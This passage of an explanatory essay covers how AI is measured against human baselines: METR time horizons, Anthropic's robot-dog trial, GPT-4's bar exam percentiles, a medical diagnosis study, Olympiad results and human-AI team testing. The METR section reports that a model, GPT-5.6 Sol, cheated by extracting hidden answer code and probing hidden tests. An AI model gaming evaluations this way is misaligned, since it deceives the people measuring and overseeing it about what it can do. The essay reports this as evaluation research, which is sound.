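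The second kind of learning is probably closer to how employers hope a new worker will improve on the job. Most jobs come with some instructions, and it can take weeks to find out that a decision was bad. But Epoch's evidence comes from a single game, and a model that plays it badly might still improve at work that is more like its training.

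## Human working time as a measure: METR's time horizons and a robot dog

Most work has no score, opponent or standard number of moves, so comparing machines with people requires another unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, uses the time a skilled person takes to do a task. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The best models' horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The trend is well supported, but people often misread the individual figures, and the most recent ones are very uncertain.

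### From timed people to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names, for example, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every task.

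METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, in a harness that lets it use a computer, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

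METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. METR fits h and β to the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on 27-minute tasks and even on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, which are about 3.4 doublings longer. The odds therefore fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length.

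| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds, from the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The 7-minute horizon for 90% reliability is extrapolated from the two published horizons. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a credible estimate. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explains in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. It would also require almost perfect scoring, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

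Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In March, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. These altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

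### What a five-hour horizon doesn't mean

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work on its own, as people often assume, and that models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model can also run for much longer than its horizon without achieving much, as Opus 4.5 did in *Pokémon Red*. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer in METR's sense. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work.

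At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can also vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would help only with that last group.

METR's timed professionals came to each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so it is also a mistake to treat an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of anyone's job. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on a small set of real problems in METR's code. If that ratio held for the test tasks, a task of 4 hours 49 minutes would take someone who knew the project between 16 and 58 minutes.

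Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. Kwa says horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models see the screen poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

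Most jobs also involve other people and results that software can't score. Kwa adds that some work is worth handing to a machine only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to notice. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the success rate is below 98% even for a one-minute task.

### Fast growth, slower reliability

In the 2025 paper, the longest 50% horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled at a similar rate, every 204 days, but was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was nearly 11 times shorter.

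The 50% horizon doubles every few months, but models become reliable at tasks of a given length only after the horizon has passed that length. If future models' success curves have the same slope as Opus 4.5's, the 50% horizon would have to double another 3.4 times before a model could succeed at 80% of tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes. That would take about 10 months at the fastest doubling rate or 22 months at the long-run rate. Reaching 90% would take about 16 months or nearly three years, respectively.

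The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. On the expanded set of tasks, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes. For Opus 4.6, METR's March analysis gives 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on only the private ones. Most of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, so the drop may only show how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

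### Where the scale runs out

The most capable models are the hardest to measure because METR has few tasks that are long enough. In January, 31 of the 228 tasks were rated at eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the other 26. In a March analysis, METR found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, so a task rated at 16 hours could plausibly take a person four hours.

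According to The Decoder, only five of the tasks are 16 hours or longer. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" is therefore close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the confidence interval for that result as 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating can also make a time horizon hard to measure, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

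| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know whether Sol will do the work as assigned, but it may understate what Sol could do, since Sol might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure counts finding an answer key as equivalent to days or weeks of engineering. METR judged from Sol's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

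### The defence of the trend

Kwa argues in METR's defence that it cared most about the rate of growth, which errors in individual horizons affect much less. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, and if every horizon were ten times too long, the doubling time would be the same. But a tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so it would still move the forecast date at which models reach a given horizon by 10 months at the fastest rate and 22 months at the long-run rate.

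An independent check supports him. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed attempts lengthened the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

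The defence is weaker against an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa mentions that his colleague Tom Cunningham has a similar concern: wrong estimates for the long tasks could distort the measurement of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. In his analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

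Even so, the easy stretch doesn't seem to explain the recent acceleration. Models crossed it between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the expanded set, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every 5.6 months. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, so the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months on tasks where Fithian would expect progress to be harder. This is a rough check because it uses only three models and the confidence intervals are wide.

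### Longer tasks and real research

METR extended its tests in November 2026, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

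This difference matters because developers can train a model by trial and error on any task that software can score. Kwa acknowledges that it is hard to build an automatically scored test that doesn't overestimate how well models do real work. Developers' records of their own research are a useful check, although they aren't independent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models.

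A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon would have grown far less, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude, because two points are the minimum for such a curve and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. They suggest that in real research the 50% horizon can grow as fast as in METR's trend while reliability improves much more slowly.

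In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that predictions based on METR's chart and a general index of AI capability are 33 and 41 times too high. He concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in practice.

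Part of that gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each project, while a company presumably estimates how long its own researchers would need. Naam also bases his multiples on extrapolated horizons. The last measured 80% horizon he cites, four hours for Mythos Preview, is 15 times OpenAI's figure. That is within the 5-to-18-fold range that METR found between contractors and its own staff. The models in use by October were probably more capable than Mythos Preview, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an experienced researcher's work.

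### Three trials with a robot dog

METR rates tasks by how long they take humans and ignores how long the model takes. Anthropic's Project Fetch compared human and model times directly on a physical job. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split employees with no robotics expertise into two teams and gave each a four-legged robot. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. Both teams had to steer the robot with its own controller, connect to its camera and lidar (a laser distance sensor), write a program to steer it, track its path, and detect a beach ball. Finally, they had to make the robot fetch the ball by itself. Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot when working alone.

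*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the programming steps with Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to move on. Opus 4.7 couldn't hold the physical controller, so the comparison left out the step that required it, along with the time a person would have needed to fetch the ball using Claude's steering program. The model's times are averages over three trials.

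| Part of the job | Team with only the internet | Team with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five programming steps | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Making the robot fetch the ball by itself | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |

Opus 4.7 was 19 times as fast as the better team on four steps and 22 times as fast on five. Much of its code worked on the first try, and it wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Opus 4.1. Its times varied little between trials, although one attempt at detecting the ball took much longer, probably because the model used an outdated method.

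The speed figures cover only steps that Opus 4.7 completed, like the average time on solved mazes in the earlier example. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and tried to knock the ball back to the start, but its control was too poor to succeed. People steering by hand could do this with some practice, because they saw the ball drift and corrected the next push. Opus 4.7 did no worse than the human teams, who had also failed to write a program that returned the ball.

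The experiment had only one team in each condition, and the people were beginners. The result shows a large improvement over Opus 4.1 and a large advantage over novices with this robot, but it is little evidence of how Claude compares with robotics engineers. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current versions of Claude could very likely do so too, given more time and a better harness. They give no time for that researcher on the other five steps. That comparison would have shown how much of the 20-fold difference came from the volunteers' inexperience.

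## Which people set the standard: examinations, diagnosis and contests

The volunteers in Project Fetch were new to robotics, so Claude's lead over them is weak evidence of how it compares with engineers. Professional exams and student contests look like a better source of human baselines, because many people take them under fixed rules and the AI company doesn't write the questions, but the result still depends on which people the AI is compared with. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on the US bar exam, but the same score would have been slightly below the median among people who passed.

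### One bar exam score, several percentiles

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. It has 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written answers, and the most common pass mark is 270. Researchers from Stanford and the legal technology company Casetext gave the exam to GPT-4 and reported a score of 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) described this as the 90th percentile.

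A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found no source for GPT-4's percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The researchers who ran the test had mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which cited a chart from "a recent exam administration". The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, but Illinois used to publish them for its own similar exam. GPT-4's score is close to the 90th percentile on the Illinois chart for February 2019.

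Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July.

Martínez therefore estimated where GPT-4 would rank among first-time test-takers. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve, took its centre from published averages and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. The table gives his estimates for the same GPT-4 answers.

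| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time candidates, which includes that 31% and another 31% who passed. Since 69% passed, GPT-4 beat 31 out of 69, or 45%, of those who passed. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, but in his tables that figure corresponds to a score of 300.

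Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the most accurate comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who pass if the percentile should describe lawyers. That is sensible, though no percentile is needed to tell whether GPT-4 would qualify, because its score of 298 is well above 270. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject his conclusion. His analysis is consistent with their main claim, that GPT-4 passed with an above-average score, since first-time candidates average about 288. It is also consistent with the improvement over the previous model, GPT-3.5, which he puts at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

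The written score is less reliable than the multiple-choice score. The graders were lawyers, but they did not report any training in marking the bar exam or use its official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with Maryland sample answers whose marks are unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. The true score could be higher or lower than 140.

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% correct. With other prompts, GPT-4 got 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer each question and 79.5% when he included worked examples, which put it at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. The better prompt therefore raised its multiple-choice rank by 34 percentile points, more than the 26 points it fell when the comparison group changed from the February candidates to people who passed.

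### Law exams since GPT-4

Newer models do much better on the multiple-choice questions. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 questions, for scores of at least 88.5%. Descrybe sells a competing product, so it had no incentive to overstate their scores. If extra correct answers are worth as many points as they were for GPT-4, all three models would rank in roughly the top 3% of first-time candidates on that half of the exam.

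Such percentiles will soon be harder to interpret. NCBE, which writes the exam, says that ten states and other jurisdictions used a new version in July 2026 (NCBE, 2026). It also warns against comparing scores on the two versions and notes that jurisdictions define "first-time" candidates differently (NCBE, *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction*, 2026).

Some exams have a pass mark but don't rank candidates. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* reports that GPT-5 scored 93.4% on the exam for a US privacy law certificate, where 83.3% is a definite pass. India PR Distribution's *LeXi AI, an Indian legal AI, topped AIBE* says that GPT-5.5 answered 92 of 95 questions correctly on the All India Bar Examination, in a test by the company behind LeXi. Both models would pass easily, but neither result shows how many people would have scored higher.

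Results are more mixed for written answers. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four Indian multiple-choice exams. But on a written exam about legal practice and procedure, all five graders marked it lower than the human answer, giving it an average of 68 against 82 for the human. The models in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) averaged 25.6 out of 100 on essays, but they included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024.

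A more recent comparison used law professors, who would presumably beat most bar candidates on their own subject. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that 16 professors answered 40 contract law questions and then judged answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. But a preference doesn't show how much better an answer was, or whether either answer would have passed an exam.

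Exams are also used to predict other abilities. Burden points out that a test that works for one kind of test-taker may fail for another, as a written intelligence test would for a dog. Law graduates who pass the bar have usually learned to read a contract and follow a client's instructions. A model can pass without those skills, so its score is weaker evidence that it can do a lawyer's job.

### A diagnostic system and 21 doctors

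Microsoft recruited practising doctors as the human baseline for its study of medical diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the doctors diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly, while the most accurate version of Microsoft's system diagnosed 85.5% correctly.

The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or AI system started with a few sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied the answers. If the published case didn't mention a requested test, the model generated a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A second model compared the final diagnosis with the published one. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of the second model's judgments and disagreed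 with five.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one tracks the most likely diseases, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The version that scored 85.5% used OpenAI's o3 and combined the conclusions of several panels.

The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each worked alone, without search engines, AI or other outside sources, and together they produced 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases.

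One objection to the ban is that doctors normally look things up, consult colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted to measure what the doctors themselves could do. A search could have turned up the answer, because the journal's cases are online, and some search engines display AI-written summaries. The researchers also argue that no single doctor could be expected to master such a wide range of cases, and ask whether an AI system should be compared with an individual or with a hospital team.

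Their reasons justify keeping the doctors off the open web, but not withholding printed textbooks or a colleague's advice. The question about teams also complicates their main result, because MAI-DxO imitates several panels of doctors while its human opponents worked alone. However, the simulated panels explain little of the gap in scores. With a simple prompt, o3 scored 78.6% and the older GPT-4o 49.3%, while the best of the 21 doctors scored 41%.

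The study is good evidence that these models beat unaided generalists on very difficult cases. It doesn't show how they compare with specialists who have their usual references. Microsoft could find out by giving some doctors offline textbooks and having specialists diagnose cases in their own fields.

Two other possible sources of unfairness matter less. The AI results cover all 304 cases and the doctors' only 56, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

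The doctors misdiagnosed about four in five of the study's cases, but the journal picks cases that are hard and instructive, so that error rate doesn't apply to patients in general. None of the patients was healthy, so the study couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that isn't there. The system's highest accuracy and lowest cost came from different versions. The version that scored 85.5% ordered about $7,200 of tests and visits per case, compared with about $3,000 for the doctors. A cheaper version cost about $2,400 per case and scored 79.9%.

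### Who graded the Olympiad, and under what rules

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. About 11% of the 630 contestants reached gold, and five of them had full marks. The models therefore matched some of the world's best school-age mathematicians but scored below others.

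The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions and published the proofs so that others could check them. The difference in graders matters because both models scored at the gold threshold, so losing a single point would have meant silver.

The mathematician Terence Tao, who won an Olympiad gold medal as a child, warned that month that changes to the format can greatly alter a result. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form and allows textbooks and the internet. The leader might also let the six students work together, give them hints, submit only their best solution and quietly withdraw the team if none is good enough. Tao thought students who might not win even a bronze medal under the normal rules could reach gold this way.

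AI developers have used some of these advantages. In 2024 DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 both companies said their models had worked within the contest's time limits and written their proofs in ordinary language. Google's model could still explore many approaches at once, a little like a team, and it had received general tips on Olympiad problems. Tao said he would not comment on companies' self-reported results unless the companies had disclosed their methods before the contest.

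His argument applies to the medal, which compares the models with students who each worked alone for nine hours. It doesn't make the 2025 proofs any less correct.

### How common weak baselines are

Many published comparisons have worse human baselines than these. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. In a summary for general readers, they say many studies test too few people or in effect give people and AI different tasks. Researchers also often recruit whoever is easy to find and don't report the uncertainty in the human score.

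Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline. The checklist would have helped with the bar exam, where OpenAI never said which candidates it had used. It would help less with Microsoft's study, which clearly describes its doctors and their restrictions but doesn't show what the doctors would have scored with their usual references.

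These faults are older than today's chatbots. By 2023, specialised language systems had scored above the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known test of language understanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that on most tasks people had answered only 100 questions, while the systems answered the full test. On one set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% and the best system in the paper's comparison scored 92.4%. A human score based on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

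People on another task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which gave them little reason to be careful. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key says that washing your hair with it is bad. A system that has learned the quirks of the answer key may therefore outscore a careful reader on that question. Ying and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, had people answer questions from ten AI benchmarks and also found serious flaws in the tasks and the official answers.

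The way researchers combine people's answers can change the human baseline. On several SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from a majority vote of five people, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. On another task, it was an average of individual scores, so it represented a typical person rather than a group.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people evaluated longer machine-written texts, and found that many left out important details of how the judging worked. For tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to report human results and any differences between the human and AI tests. It asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and to give readers another way to interpret the score.

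### Placing a system among everyone

One proposed remedy is to replace the many small groups with a single large one. A commenter on Claude's Pokémon run suggested comparing Claude with people picked at random from around the world. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try something similar for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge.

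They start with published tests, such as international school assessments, that show how many people answered each question correctly. A language model rates how much of each ability a question demands, from level 0 to level 5. Language models then estimate what share of the world's population, p, would answer correctly, given who took the original test. The level should correspond to that share by the formula

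L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. An AI system's level would then indicate how many people could do as well, and two systems could be compared even if they had taken different tests.

Romero and colleagues found that the base differs greatly between abilities. The last column of the table applies the formula to their estimates.

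| Ability | Estimated base | People who would succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a large volume of material | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 | Nearly everyone |

Without this correction, someone might equate level 3 in knowledge with level 3 in attention, though level 3 in knowledge is far more common. A base near 1 means the scale barely works, because questions with higher ratings are no harder for people. For questions about understanding other people's minds, the estimated difficulty even fell as the rating rose, probably because there were too few of them.

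The method depends on how well language models can predict the results of people who never took the test. Romero and colleagues checked this by giving the models results for one part of a sample, such as its younger members, and asking for the whole sample's success rate. On a set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by three or four percentage points on average. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's own results correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the ranking of questions worse on that test.

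Romero and colleagues expect better models to close this gap. But estimating a sample's results from one part of it is much easier than estimating the whole world's, and nobody has worldwide results to check the estimates against. They also warn that the models have Western biases and that errors grow with cultural distance.

Even a perfect scale of this kind would answer only some questions. Almost nobody in the world has studied American law, so GPT-4's bar exam answers would put it far above the 99th percentile of humanity. Someone choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer would learn more from the 45th percentile.

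### Testing people and AI together

Another remedy is to have people and AI solve tasks together instead of competing. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose such "centaur evaluations" in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. To choose a writing assistant, for example, researchers would have many people write with different models and compare the results.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that tests of AI working alone encourage developers to replace people. They want benchmarks to reward skills that matter in a team, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. Whether benchmarks influence jobs that much is hard to establish, but there is also a simpler reason to test people and AI together. If a doctor will make the final decision, a hospital needs to know how well the doctor does with the system, which neither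 85.5% nor 19.9% measures.

How well people and AI perform as a team can't be worked out from their separate scores. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI together judged the quality of medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. Another study found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination and trust. A more accurate model can even make the team perform worse if people find it harder to predict when the model will be wrong.

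The proposed first test would use real software problems to compare a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI taking turns. Researchers would measure how many problems each group solves, how long it takes, and whether people accept the AI's good suggestions and reject its bad ones. They would also test people without help before and after, to see whether working with the AI had improved their skills.

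Tests with real participants are slow and expensive, and the results vary with the people who take part. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore save them for systems close to use, and screen earlier systems with cheap tests of the AI by itself. For the stage in between, they suggest testing with AI models that imitate human partners, though they concede that current ones probably don't reproduce people's tiredness, biases or variety.

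Tests of people working with AI also require a choice of reference population. A novice may gain a great deal from a system that slows an expert down, and two equally good programmers may differ in how well they work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI a particularly important source of error and recommend learning to measure it first. Where a machine will act without a person, as a driverless car does for most of a journey, how it performs alone still matters most.

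## What people infer from a machine's successes and failures

People often decide whether to give a task to an AI system without ever having seen it tested on that task. Instead, they guess from successes and failures on other tasks that they have seen or read about. Similar guesses about other people are usually right, since someone who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add. Experiments suggest that people guess about AI in much the same way, which can lead them to expect too much or too little of it.

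### Hard for people, hard for machines

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that a machine struggles with the same problems they do. They gave adults 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, they also gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

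Another 911 participants then predicted ChatGPT's results, and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus.

| | Predicted for a person | Predicted for ChatGPT | ChatGPT's actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 64% | 80% | 82% |
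| Easiest problems | About 85% | About 90% | About 80% |
| Hardest problems | About 30% | About 65% | About 80% |
| Fall for each extra 10 points of difficulty | 6.6 points | 3.2 points | Almost none |

On average, participants predicted ChatGPT's performance almost correctly, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux next showed each participant one result and asked for a new prediction about a different, hard problem. By their estimates, a success on a typical hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

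ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and newer models may fail in a different pattern. If a model failed mainly at problems people find hard, the same habit would produce good predictions.

### Why the inference works for people

Dreyfuss and Raux separate two assumptions behind the habit. The first is that performance depends on a single underlying ability, so a better performer does at least as well on every task. The second is that tasks have the same order of difficulty for machines as for people. They write the second assumption as

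perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

where λ is 0 for someone who knows exactly what the machine finds hard and 1 for someone who relies entirely on what people find hard.

An invented example shows what goes wrong when λ is 1. A strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. A strong machine solves 90% of both kinds, and a weak machine solves 60% of both. An observer starts out thinking that strong and weak are equally likely, sees one answer, and uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities.

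| What the observer sees | Chance that the student is strong | Chance that the machine is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 60% |
| Success on a hard problem | 86% | 60% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 20% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% | 20% |

Someone who judged the machine by the student's figures would be too impressed by a hard success and too discouraged by an easy failure.

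One success or failure often indicates what else a person can do, because human abilities tend to go together. Schools teach arithmetic before calculus, and people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A language model learns from text on many subjects at once, so it can pick up an advanced skill without first mastering the simpler ones a person would need.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a related reason why short exams work for people: people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions reveal the mistake. A model that misunderstands in ways no person does could answer those questions correctly and still fail others.

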